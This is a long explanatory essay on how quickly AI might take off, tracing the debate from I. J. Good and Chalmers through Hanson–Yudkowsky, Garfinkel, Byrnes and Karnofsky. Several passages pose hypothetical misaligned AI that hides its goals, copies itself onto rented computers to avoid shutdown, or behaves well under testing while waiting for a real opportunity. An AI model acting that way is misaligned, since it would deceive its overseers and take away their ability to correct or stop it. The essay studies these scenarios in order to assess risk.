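# Sudden or gradual intelligence explosion, and the criticism of scenarios that skip ahead

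## What is in dispute: how fast AI takes off and what arrives first

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems (recursive self-improvement), so progress keeps speeding up. Takeoff is the period in which AI would go from roughly human-level usefulness to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers disagree about how long takeoff would last and whether it would be smooth. Many well-known warnings about superintelligence describe one extremely capable system appearing in a world otherwise like the present one. Critics object that weaker systems would come first and change that world before the strong one arrived.

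### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Retellings often omit this condition, but Gizmodo's includes it.

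The philosopher David Chalmers turned this into numbered premises in *The Singularity* (2010). Slightly simplified, they run:

1. Before long there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI that exceeds the cleverest human by as much as the cleverest human exceeds a mouse.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers means anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Good's reasoning supports the third premise. Chalmers takes "soon after" to mean "within decades", though he allows that "within years" would not be unreasonable. A reader can therefore accept all three premises and still expect takeoff to last thirty years.

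The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth that the third premise requires. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he points out that good ideas usually get harder to find as a field matures. A billion dollars of research bought more than forty new approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chipmakers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware between 1971 and 2014, but only by increasing spending and staff fast enough to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. If AI research behaves the same way, each generation of machines faces a harder problem than the last. These figures come from human researchers, who can't copy themselves, so they don't refute Good's argument, but they do show that better designers don't automatically lead to an explosion. That depends on whether the designers improve faster than the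 problems get harder, a question economists and AI researchers have since modeled mathematically.

Good's premises and Thorstad's objection both leave open what the world will look like when the first ultraintelligent machine appears. Good gave a more concrete account in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). In it, engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they build one with that of a baby, and for a small percentage more, one with that of a baby Newton. They educate this machine, teach it how it works and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Science then develops explosively. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

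The same essay describes a second kind of machine, "merely fantastically useful" for finding information, translating languages and writing uninspired poetry. Good expected such machines to transform research and trade, but presented them as what people might have to settle for if machine intelligence reached a limit. The useful machines could equally come first and the explosion afterwards. Gradualism is the view that weaker versions of every dangerous capability will exist, and matter, before the strong version does.

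### Speed and shape

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies a takeoff as fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades to centuries. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review that language models drafted and RAND Corporation researchers directed and checked, sets out this scale. People often confuse the speed of a takeoff with whether it is continuous, meaning each system is only a little better than the last, or discontinuous, meaning one system jumps far ahead of the trend.

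Suppose a single number measures ability at AI research, with 100 for a top human team and 1,000 for superintelligence. In one future, a company releases a new model every month, each about 21 percent better than the last, and the score climbs smoothly from 100 to 1,000 in a year. In another, a single discovery raises the best system's score from 100 to 300 over a weekend. Progress then slows to 14 percent a year, and the score reaches 1,000 nine years later.

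A legislature that needs two years to pass a law is too late in the first future but has time to spare in the second. An engineer who wants to use the previous model to check the new one is better off in the first, because models are released monthly and last month's is nearly as good as this month's. In the second, nothing else comes close to the new system after the weekend jump, and the nine years that follow don't help the engineer check it when it first arrives.

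Takeoff can also be measured by economic growth. The AI researcher Paul Christiano's test is whether world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Sarma and colleagues point out that measures of capability and of economic change can give different results, because a company may improve its systems for months before selling them. Progress that is continuous for the company's staff could then look like a jump to everyone else. Sarma and colleagues also describe a third camp, which expects shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight to put a decade or more between AI that can do all research and development and superintelligent AI.

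### One story, told twice

In one scenario, a company finishes training an AI that is better than every human expert at research, hacking and persuasion. The AI's goals differ slightly from what the company intended. It hides the difference, copies itself onto rented computers, raises money, and within a month controls so much that nobody can shut it down.

The story's ending needs little argument in the first version, where the AI appears in a world that has never seen anything like it. Human programmers wrote and checked the software that guards banks and power grids, and nobody has ever caught an AI concealing a goal. The company's engineers can't interpret what goes on inside their system and have no other AI to help them.

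The scenario changes if five years of weaker systems come before the strong one. In the first year, AI is about as good as a competent professional at finding security holes, and banks use it to close theirs. In the third year, a less able system with a flaw similar to the strong one's clumsily tries to copy itself off its owner's machines, and engineers stop it. By the fifth year, thousands of AI researchers are running experiments on how such flaws arise. The strong system may still get control when it arrives, but the first version of the scenario, which leaves out these years, is no guide to whether it will.

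If takeoff is gradual, defences are better by the time the most capable AI arrives, because a nearly equal AI has already searched software for security holes and fewer remain. However, attackers will have had the same AI, and many people install updates late. There will also have been warnings, and a real incident can persuade people whom arguments did not. How useful the warnings are depends on how developers respond. Customers complain about faults they can see, so companies have reason to fix those and little reason to look for others. Five years of such repairs could leave only the hidden faults.

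Researchers in the second scenario also have better tools. They can use AI to run safety experiments and monitor other AI, provided they can tell good work from bad and the monitoring AI is trustworthy. They have had more time to understand what they are building, though time doesn't guarantee understanding. I. J. Good thought people would need to learn more about the brain or human thought to design an ultraintelligent machine, but developers built large language models without a detailed account of how the finished models work.

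The five years also bring dangers. Criminals and governments get capable hacking tools. Companies hand over payments, factories and their own programming to AI, so the strong system has more to seize and possibly other AIs to recruit. Having seen how useful the weaker systems are, rivals compete harder to build the next one.

An order-of-arrival assumption is a premise, stated or hidden, about which capability, tool or piece of understanding comes before which. One example is that superhuman hacking comes before near-human automated defence. A skip-ahead scenario is a thought experiment that starts with a very capable AI and leaves out the systems that would have come before it. The second telling also depends on order-of-arrival assumptions, namely that banks get the hole-finding AI in time to use it and that a clumsy escape comes before a competent one. A critic who rejects the first telling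 because of its order should give some reason to believe the order in the second.

### The premise a story can hide

A person can believe that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would take over if it appeared tomorrow, without expecting one to appear tomorrow. Someone who argues only for this claim and then concludes that takeover is likely has assumed, without defending it, that a superintelligence will appear in a world like this one. That assumption is a forecast, and it needs evidence about how technologies develop.

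Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Let *S* be the arrival of superintelligence, *T* a takeover, *W₀* a world without strong earlier systems and *W₁* a world with them. If these are the only two possibilities, then

P(*T* | *S*) = P(*T* | *S*, *W₀*) × P(*W₀* | *S*) + P(*T* | *S*, *W₁*) × P(*W₁* | *S*).

Suppose takeover has a 90 percent chance in *W₀* and a 30 percent chance in *W₁*, and superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of arriving in *W₀*. The total chance of takeover is 0.18 + 0.24, or 42 percent, whereas someone who considered only *W₀* would have said 90 percent. If the chance of takeover in *W₁* is instead 85 percent, the total is 86 percent, and the dispute about order barely affects the conclusion. A critic therefore has to show both that a scenario skips ahead and that what it skips would change the outcome.

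The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" in a reply to John Searle's Chinese Room, a story about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. An intuition pump is a thought experiment that leads its audience to a conclusion by making it feel obvious. Dennett wasn't against them, and in *Intuition Pumps* he described the great works of philosophy as "technically full of holes but utterly memorable and vivid". His advice was to "turn the knobs", which means changing the details one at a time to see which of them produce the intuition. In a talk for Big Think, he did this to the tale of Mr. Puppet, a criminal whom scientists designed to be a psychopath and whom readers are supposed to excuse for that reason. The first detail he picked out was the scientists' evil intent.

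The story of the escaping AI can be told under many different assumptions. The new system could be five years of progress ahead of the next best one, or five weeks. It also matters who owns the next best system and whether they trust it. The meaning of "a world like today's" changes too. In 2008 that world had no useful general-purpose AI, whereas Sarma and colleagues describe AI that already helps AI researchers write code, design experiments and review the literature. If the story ends the same way under all these assumptions, the order in which systems arrive doesn't affect the outcome.

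Vividness also distorts judgements of probability. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy. They told people about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent chose the second, which can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake. One group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that Washington and Moscow would then break off relations. They gave a higher figure than a separate group who estimated the chance of a break in relations for any reason.

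Adding detail to a scenario makes it seem more likely but makes it less probable. This counts against any scenario with dates and characters, including gradual ones. It also applies to scenarios that skip ahead, even though they have few details. "A superintelligence appears, and nothing before it mattered much" combines two claims that must both be true, and the second is easy to miss because it doesn't describe an event.

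Skip-ahead scenarios have legitimate uses, such as testing a safety rule against an extreme case, much as physicists use limiting cases. One such rule is that a person must approve everything an AI does. An AI that could persuade any reviewer of anything would defeat this rule, which shows that the rule depends on the reviewer's judgement and stops working somewhere between present systems and that one. The scenario doesn't show where that happens, and people may have a better rule by then, perhaps one that weaker AI helped them find.

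### Why the order matters in practice

The largest practical question is how much people can learn by trial and error. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, is pessimistic. Its *The Problem* (2025) argues that many of the difficulties in getting a superintelligence to pursue the right goals don't show up in systems too weak to be dangerous, so developers will have to solve them on their first attempt with a dangerous one.

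Much depends on two thresholds: the level of ability at which AIs start to plot against their makers, and the level at which a plot would succeed. If plotting starts well below the second level, researchers can study it in systems whose plots would fail, and test remedies. If it starts well above, people will have very capable AI to help them before any of it turns on them. The dangerous case is when the thresholds are close together, and a quick or discontinuous takeoff shortens the time between them. A serious objection is that an AI able to tell a test from a real opportunity may behave well in every test, however many years testing continues. Gradual progress gives people more evidence before the first real opportunity, but they still have to generalise from it correctly.

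The expected order also affects what is worth doing now. Anyone who expects a jump has to finish the safety work beforehand, and should assume that the few people already worried will do most of it. If takeoff is gradual, companies whose products misbehave will do much of the obvious work for commercial reasons, so farsighted people do better to look for what those companies will neglect. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it can make sense to give up some time before takeoff to get more during it.

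Steering during takeoff requires measuring AI progress. Tom Davidson, who studied takeoff at the funder Open Philanthropy, recommended in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* that AI companies track the pace of software progress, test whether AI can do hard research tasks unaided, and measure how much it speeds up their own staff. Outside oversight and strong security should be in place by the time those measurements show AI accelerating AI research. Sarma and colleagues propose similar triggers for government action, among them AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or that substantially automate more than half of AI research. They add that if takeoff comes soon and is fast, there may be no time to observe it before responding, which is a reason to prepare for several scenarios at once.

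People can also try to change which technologies arrive first. An argument map of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes the principle of differential technological development, which calls for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones. Funding automated software repair before AI becomes good at hacking would be one way to apply it.

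## One small project overtakes the world: the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate of 2008

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated, in a long series of blog posts, whether a single AI project could quickly overtake the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts, guest contributions, and the transcript of a live rematch in 2011. "Foom" was their word for a fast jump in one AI's ability. Both expected machine intelligence to transform the economy eventually. Hanson thought the whole economy would speed up together, while Yudkowsky thought one project might bring about the change alone. Hanson saw a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-written program would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10 percent.

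### UberTool

Hanson began with ordinary tools. People use lathes to make better drills, which may help them make better lathes. When such a loop is short and the tools help each other a lot, the whole set improves quickly for a while, but these bursts usually run out. Hanson counted at most three in human history that were big and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

He then asked his readers to imagine a venture capitalist who receives a business plan from a company called UberTool. The plan runs as follows:

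1. UberTool picks a set of tools that it expects to improve one another.
2. It spends millions pushing them through a burst of mutual improvement.
3. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps the main improvements to itself and concentrates on tools that make its own tool developers more productive.
4. It carries on in private until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries.
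5. It then bursts out and "takes over the world".

With so much to gain, even a tiny chance of success would justify the investment. Hanson asked what it would take to convince the investor that there was even a tiny chance. He then asked why anyone who rejects UberTool's plan should accept the same plan when the tools are parts of an AI.

Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something as important as the invention of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and that farming was too low a standard.

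The American engineer Douglas Engelbart had already tried something close to UberTool's plan. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and he then led a skilled team that did this for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart never claimed that his team might take over the world, but it had about as good a start as UberTool could hope for. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson saw no sign that its tools had made the team radically productive, even at making tools.

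Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need a few key ideas and thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. A company that works in secret gives up most of that community's help. Still, Engelbart's is only one case. His tools also left all the thinking to people, which Yudkowsky thought explained Engelbart's failure, because better tools did little to improve the minds designing the next ones.

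Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. A lead tends to grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when past wins bring in resources for the next round. It tends to shrink when companies buy parts from each other, follow common standards or can learn what their rivals are doing. The earliest life on Earth seems to have left no trace of any rival form, but farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had become harder to keep secret.

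Carl Shulman, a guest in the debate, gave a reason why a leader might refuse to trade. Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be emulations, which are scanned human brains running on computers. In Shulman's scenario, the first company able to run emulations cheaply could use them to develop better ones, so each dollar it spent on research would bring in far more than a rival's dollar. Selling the technology would give the secret away. In a related exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson replied that using a product privately isn't free, because the owner forgoes what buyers would have paid. A company whose lead is growing quickly may still do better to forgo the sales, so the dispute depends on how fast a company can improve its technology privately.

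Another guest, the economist James Miller, argued that weak early emulations would change the world before strong ones arrived, mainly by starting a race. The first emulation might need rented hardware worth billions of dollars and take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. But everyone would expect the cost to fall, so governments would put trillions into national projects years before emulations dominated the economy.

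Hanson wanted forecasts to rest on concepts that had already proved useful on past cases. He argued that economists had spent decades testing theories of growth and innovation, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out his own concepts, which few other people had tried. Yudkowsky replied that grouping human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI together as similar events nearly assumes Hanson's conclusion. Someone can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because they know what the poison does to nerves and muscles. Yudkowsky preferred the second approach, reasoning from mechanisms, because no list of earlier events would have led anyone to predict the first molecule that copied itself. With this method, however, a person can be wrong about a mechanism for years without finding out.

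### A program that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky started from I. J. Good's self-improving machine and tried to explain why such a machine would differ from everything before it. Natural selection produced cats, but cats don't change how natural selection works. Only a few of its products, such as DNA and sex, have changed it, and biologists use them to divide the history of life. People invented science, but scientists still think with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. In both cases, whatever does the improving stays almost fixed. An AI that could rewrite all of its own code would have no part protected from change.

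He illustrated the difference with a laborer pushing a wheelbarrow. If *x* is the distance covered and the laborer walks at a constant speed *c*, then

d*x*/d*t* = *c*, so *x* = *ct*,

and the graph is a straight line. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, then

d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, so *x* = *x*₀e^(*kt*),

and growth is exponential.

Exponential growth can be slow, however. If *k* is 0.03 per year, *x* takes 23 years to double. The analogy doesn't establish how large *k* is or whether it stays constant as improvements get harder to find, which is the difficulty Thorstad later raised.

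Yudkowsky expected that a weak AI would barely improve itself, just as a chimpanzee could not redesign its own brain, while an AI above some threshold would take off. In an invented example, two AIs each become 50 percent more capable in their first round of self-improvement. One keeps gaining 50 percent every round and is about 58 times as capable after ten rounds. The other's percentage gain halves each round, so it never reaches even 2.4 times its original ability.

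Yudkowsky cited apes as evidence that a small change can carry a mind over such a threshold. Humans and chimpanzees separated a few million years ago, and most of the evolution that produced the human brain also produced the chimpanzee's. In a dialogue, *Surprised by Brains*, he imagined two observers who have never seen an intelligent species. The skeptical one reasons that chimpanzees share 95 percent of their genome with humans and will therefore be 95 percent as good at trading ideas. In fact, chimpanzees did not keep up, and they play no part in the human economy. If AI development contains a similar step, a rival nearly as advanced as the leader could be just as helpless.

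Hanson attributed humans' advantage over chimpanzees to culture. Language let people pass on what they learned, and their descendants kept adding to it. He suggested that a group of humans with somewhat better brains, left alone in a forest, would still lose to a society that had this inheritance. If he is right, the comparison with chimpanzees shows what happens when a species starts to accumulate knowledge, and is weaker evidence of what one improved brain can do. But an AI could read everything people have written, so culture wouldn't protect humanity for long. Competing AIs could read it too, making it harder for any one of them to get far ahead.

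Yudkowsky's best-known image comes from *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), an essay he published a few months before the debate. He complains that people picture intelligence as a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. His own drawing puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end of a line that continues far to the right. The village idiot and Einstein have brains with the same parts, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell which of them was the genius. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing in 2006, he told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

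The drawing shows distance between brain designs, not time. It supports a sudden takeoff only if AI researchers move along the line at a fairly steady pace. AI would then take decades to reach the level of the village idiot and pass Einstein almost immediately afterward, leaving society little time with AI of ordinary human ability. But even a small improvement in design could take years if each step needed new hardware or a long series of experiments.

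### Whether the useful parts come separately

The two men also made different assumptions about which useful things would exist before a very powerful AI did. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), which checks their predictions against later events, collects the passages. Yudkowsky thought that about ten insights, and possibly only one or two important ones, separated the AI of his day from human level, and that they would be of limited use until they were combined. He thought an AI that did biology research as well as a person would need a whole mind, which could learn many other jobs. He compared building an AI that could do only the one job to having a global economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

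Hanson assumed that useful parts would arrive separately, in large numbers and from many companies. New technologies tend to start with many different designs and then settle on a few, and once designs are similar, an improvement to one helps the others. Yudkowsky saw little chance that AIs would share improvements this way. The programs he knew of had such different designs that they couldn't exchange what they had learned. Even two AIs with the same design would form their own concepts of an apple when they first saw one, and would store their later thoughts in what amounted to different languages.

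Hanson's argument depends on common standards and a market in components developing before any AI can improve itself without help, while Yudkowsky's depends on one project bringing the crucial parts together before those standards and that market develop.

### Garfinkel's criticism of the brain in a box

In the 2011 rematch, the AI Yudkowsky had in mind was called "a brain in a box in a basement". Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticised this picture in an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020). Garfinkel considered AI safety work among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but he objected to some of the arguments for it because they relied on toy thought experiments and on very large jumps in a single system's ability.

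In the brain-in-a-box picture, the world has only narrow AI, such as chess programs, and then one system appears that can do everything. Garfinkel described another possibility, in which AI can do new tasks each year, and individual systems also handle a wider range of tasks, plan further ahead and need less supervision. Eventually some system can do everything a person can, but by then it may already be far better than people at most of those things. Many other very capable systems, some broad and some specialised, may also be in use.

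If AI develops like this, people should see small versions of its safety problems before large ones. A system that matters but can't destroy the world will deceive its designers or do something else they didn't intend, and they will have a chance to find out why. Garfinkel didn't think this guarantees a good response. He gave the example of climate change, which people saw coming and still haven't dealt with adequately. But he thought they were much better off than if they had woken one day to find the climate transformed.

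Garfinkel also questioned the order of events in the paperclip story, which Bostrom made famous. In the story, a machine that is already superintelligent is told to produce paperclips, and it turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. Real developers shape a system's abilities and goals at the same time, often through the same training. A company that trained an AI to run a paperclip factory would notice if an early version melted down the forklifts for wire, and would correct it long before any version could destroy a city. Garfinkel added that machine learning can already produce behavior too subtle for anyone to specify exactly, such as recognising faces or flying a helicopter, and he saw no obvious reason why human preferences should be different.

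He also distrusted arguments that count possible designs, because predicting what people will build requires looking at how they build it. Most possible arrangements of an airplane's windows leave at least one open, but nobody expects airlines to fly planes with open windows. Similarly, even if most possible minds would have goals that are disastrous for people, that does not show that the minds people build will have such goals.

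This is a good argument against taking the paperclip story literally, but it is weaker against an AI that understands what its developers want and does it for its own reasons. Training rewards good behavior, and several different goals can produce the same behavior while developers are watching. The factory's owners would correct an AI that melts forklifts, but they might never notice one that behaves well while waiting for a chance to pursue a different goal.

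*A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* (2020), a pair of talks for an AI safety reading group, objects that several of the arguments Garfinkel attacked don't appear in either Bostrom's book or the 2008 debate. That may be so, but the debate does include the "brain in a box" scenario, since Yudkowsky predicted a local jump within "weeks or hours" to something far smarter than anything else around.

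The reply's point about AI research is stronger. Howie Lempel, who conducted the interview, had asked Garfinkel to suppose that narrow AIs were very good at programming AI, among other things. Garfinkel answered about science in general, and the reply argues that Lempel should have pressed him. If AI becomes very good at AI research while it is still poor at much else, it might supply the missing abilities quickly, and a gradual process could end abruptly. Garfinkel's picture avoids this problem only if AI research proves about as hard to automate as other skilled work, or if automating it doesn't speed up progress very much.

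### How AI developed after 2008

Later events did not support Yudkowsky's view of hardware. He expected better algorithms to matter more than greater computing power, and guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or even from 1996. But the modern period of AI began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program that ran on graphics chips so that its creators could train a much larger network. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that the computing power used to train AI then doubled about every six months until 2020. That is a 65,000-fold increase over eight years. Large companies paid for most of the leading systems, and small groups without access to big computers fell behind.

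Hanson was also right that designs would converge and that improvements would spread. Most leading systems now use the same type of neural network, the transformer, and a better transformer helps with speech and images as well as text. Engineers can combine two related image generators by averaging the numbers inside them, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's claim that two AIs' thoughts would be in different languages.

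Hanson did worse at predicting which technology would succeed. He thought well of Cyc, a project whose staff typed in facts about the world by hand, and Yudkowsky correctly dismissed it. Hanson also expected brain emulations to come slightly before hand-written AI. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) observes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, which makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. Paul Christiano has since taken over as the main defender of gradual takeoff.

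Both men could find support in other results. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go without studying human games, and Yudkowsky said this showed how little a good design needed human knowledge. Hanson replied that he had always expected such quick progress from narrow tools. Language models are much more general than a Go program, and their developers train them on a large share of everything people have written. But a fairly simple design has turned out to work across many subjects, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

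Hanson comes out slightly ahead on the scorecard. His successes deserve extra weight here because shared improvements and expensive hardware directly affect whether a small project can overtake the world, while the failure of Cyc doesn't.

AI also took longer to get from village idiot to Einstein than Yudkowsky's drawing suggests. The first large language models date from 2018. By 2023 GPT-4 could write and reason better than many people on a wide range of tasks, but AI first reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. In mathematics, even getting from GPT-4 to the level of the best school students took more than two years, compared with about five from the first large language models to GPT-4. AI also passed through the human range at different times for different abilities. GPT-4 knew more facts than any person but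 still made mistakes that a child wouldn't.

None of this rules out a later jump. Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens once AI can improve itself without much human help, and people directed most of the progress up to 2023. But AI became useful to millions of people, and worth billions of dollars to its makers, well before it could improve itself this way. A theory that the crucial parts are worth little until they are combined didn't predict this.

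### Byrnes's defence of a sudden takeoff

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues to making AI safe, thinks this history is about the wrong kind of AI. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, predicts that language models will never become superintelligent, however large they get. He expects superintelligence to come from an undiscovered method that resembles how the human brain learns. He guesses that it is probably 5 to 25 years away.

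His main evidence is the cortex, the outer part of the brain, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning system of about a hundred million repeating units. The instructions for building the whole brain fit in a small genome, and this one design, unmodified, has produced farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" and that language models lack it. Their developers make up for this with huge amounts of computing power and engineering.

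From this, Byrnes estimates that training a human-level system from scratch might take no more than one gaming graphics chip. Once the new method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research. The calendar time could be two years at most, or a single training run could pass both points in the same week. None of these estimates depends on AI improving itself. He thinks that an AI good enough to do excellent AI research will already be extremely capable at everything else, so self-improvement would only shorten the last part of a takeoff that was already sudden.

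Byrnes attributes the years between weak and expert language models to how they learn. They imitate human writing, so they acquire many human skills early, but further progress is hard. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Until it caught up with language models, it would do nothing they didn't already do better, and few people would take much notice of it. By the time it surpassed them, the hard part would be over. Byrnes challenges believers in a smooth takeoff to name an obstacle that would let such a system do impressive work but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research.

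Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered the challenge in a comment on Byrnes's post. He argued that an early version of the brain-like method might need a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and that closing this gap would take a while. In the meantime, the method would still be useful to anyone with enough chips. Greenblatt therefore expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big computer cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

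He also doubted that a simple core means quick development. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but they still took years of work. Chess and Go programs also took many years to get from the level of a competent player to that of the world champion. Greenblatt estimated that even with AlphaZero's method, getting from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. Developers could also combine a brain-like system with imitation of human writing, which would make it useful sooner and smooth out its progress.

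Byrnes responds to part of this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which examines estimates that the computing power needed to train a language model of a given quality halves every six to eight months. People often take such figures as a sign that any AI method will need years of refinement. Byrnes argues that the gains come largely from language models' dependence on data and computing power, which a brain-like system wouldn't share. Nobody can check this until such a system exists.

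The evolution of the brain supports both sides of the debate. Evolution works by small changes, and each had to be useful, or at least harmless, when it appeared. This suggests that partial versions of the brain's method also work. But engineers copying a finished machine don't have to add the parts in the order its inventors developed them. Someone rebuilding a steam engine might fit an essential valve last, and the engine wouldn't run until then.

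Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), expects a new method to take over where language models stop and to continue at about the same rate. As long as larger language models keep getting better, the leading companies have little reason to risk switching to something else. If progress stalls, they will try alternatives that already exist. This would keep the trend smooth and the work inside large companies. But he also points out that most of the five years between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that companies now have the computers. A new method that could use all of them immediately might produce a larger jump than the transformer did.

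Byrnes anticipated the question of why nobody had already found such a powerful method. He replied that people sometimes overlook good ideas for a long time, such as putting wheels on suitcases, and that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize. He also expected language models to remain research aids, like a search engine or a programming library. But AI that can do original research may well help find the brain-like method, and the companies that own that AI would probably be the first to know about it.

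That AI developed in large companies on rising budgets therefore does not refute Byrnes's theory. He can say that language models needed the money because they lack the simple core, and a small group might still find a cheap method. But that group would have to complete the method before a large company noticed and copied it. The years between weak and expert systems are a bigger problem for him. His explanation works only if the parts of the new method are nearly worthless until the last one is in place. Yudkowsky made the same assumption about AI in general in 2008, and it turned out to be wrong.

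Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive in a world much like the present one, except with better and cheaper language models, which he thinks won't help much. Even if moderately capable brain-like AIs spread everywhere for five years beforehand, he thinks the superintelligence would still find weaknesses that none of them could see or fix, and could crush them all. He reaches the same conclusion with more intermediate stages, but only because he expects at least one step to be large enough for the newest AI to overpower everything before it.

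Part of the theory can be tested before any brain-like AI exists. Byrnes predicts that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. If they do, the world will already have AI that can carry out long, difficult projects by itself, and a brain-like system would have much stronger competitors than Byrnes expects.

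## Advisory tools before independent agents: Karnofsky's objection of 2012

The 2008 debate was about how far one AI project could pull ahead of the rest. Four years later, Holden Karnofsky questioned a different part of the case for AI danger, the assumption that a very powerful AI would act by itself. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. People kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend it.

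The institute wanted to work out how to give a superintelligence goals compatible with human ones before anyone built it. It called this "Friendliness theory". Karnofsky imagined the institute switching on an all-powerful AI that followed such a theory, after a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the theory. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He thought such testing would be possible with a kind of AI that the institute had hardly discussed.

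### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can. It scores possible routes by distance and traffic, displays the best one, and lets the driver ask for another. It doesn't drive the car, and it has no goal that misleading the driver would serve. Karnofsky called such software a tool. A tool calculates from a fixed set of data which action would best serve some purpose, then shows the user that action and its likely results. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

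In nearly all the software Karnofsky knew, calculating and acting were separate steps, so a programmer could leave out the acting. IBM's Watson competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could just as easily list its candidate answers with a score for each. Karnofsky therefore expected very capable AI to work as a tool by default. He distinguished such a tool from the "oracle" that the institute did discuss, an AI with its own goals that people confine and ask questions.

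### The argument about order

Karnofsky had made his clearest claims about the order of development a year earlier, in a phone call and emails with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute's work. In the exchange, published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), he expected that in any field, including the understanding of intelligence, a person working with a computer would surpass human ability before a computer alone did. It therefore seemed to him that developing Friendliness theory with the methods of 2011 was "a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and suspected that the institute's concepts wouldn't apply at all to what eventually happened.

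Set out in premises, the argument runs:

1. In any field, people working with computers will surpass unaided people before computers can do without people.
2. This includes the study of intelligence and of how to make AI safe.
3. Programmers can make most software show its results instead of acting on them, and the same will be true of very capable AI.
4. An AI that only shows its results has no reason to deceive its user.
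5. An AI that can greatly improve itself without help will already be good enough to serve as a superb adviser.
6. So before anyone launches a very powerful agent, people will have much better help in understanding and testing it than they have now.

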